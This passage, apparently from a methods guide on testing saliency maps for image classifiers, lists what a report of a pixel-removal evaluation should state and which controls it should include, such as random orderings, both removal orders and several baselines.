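- the replacement's numerical value, and whether the test applies it before or after normalisation, because zero can mean black or grey
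- the size of the regions and steps, because coarse steps can miss an early fall
- how pixel scores become a ranking, including signs and ties, because the same map can give several orders
- the output and class that the curve follows, because logits and probabilities can favour different maps
- the stopping point and the exact formula for the area, because undivided sums grow with the number of steps
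- the software version and any defaults left unchanged, because other researchers need them to repeat the test

It should also include these controls:

- random ordering with regions of the same size, to show how far the score falls without a map
- both removal orders, because a map can do well in one and badly in the other
- several baselines of different kinds, because a lead may depend on one of them
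- the spread of paired differences over images, because a few photographs can decide an average
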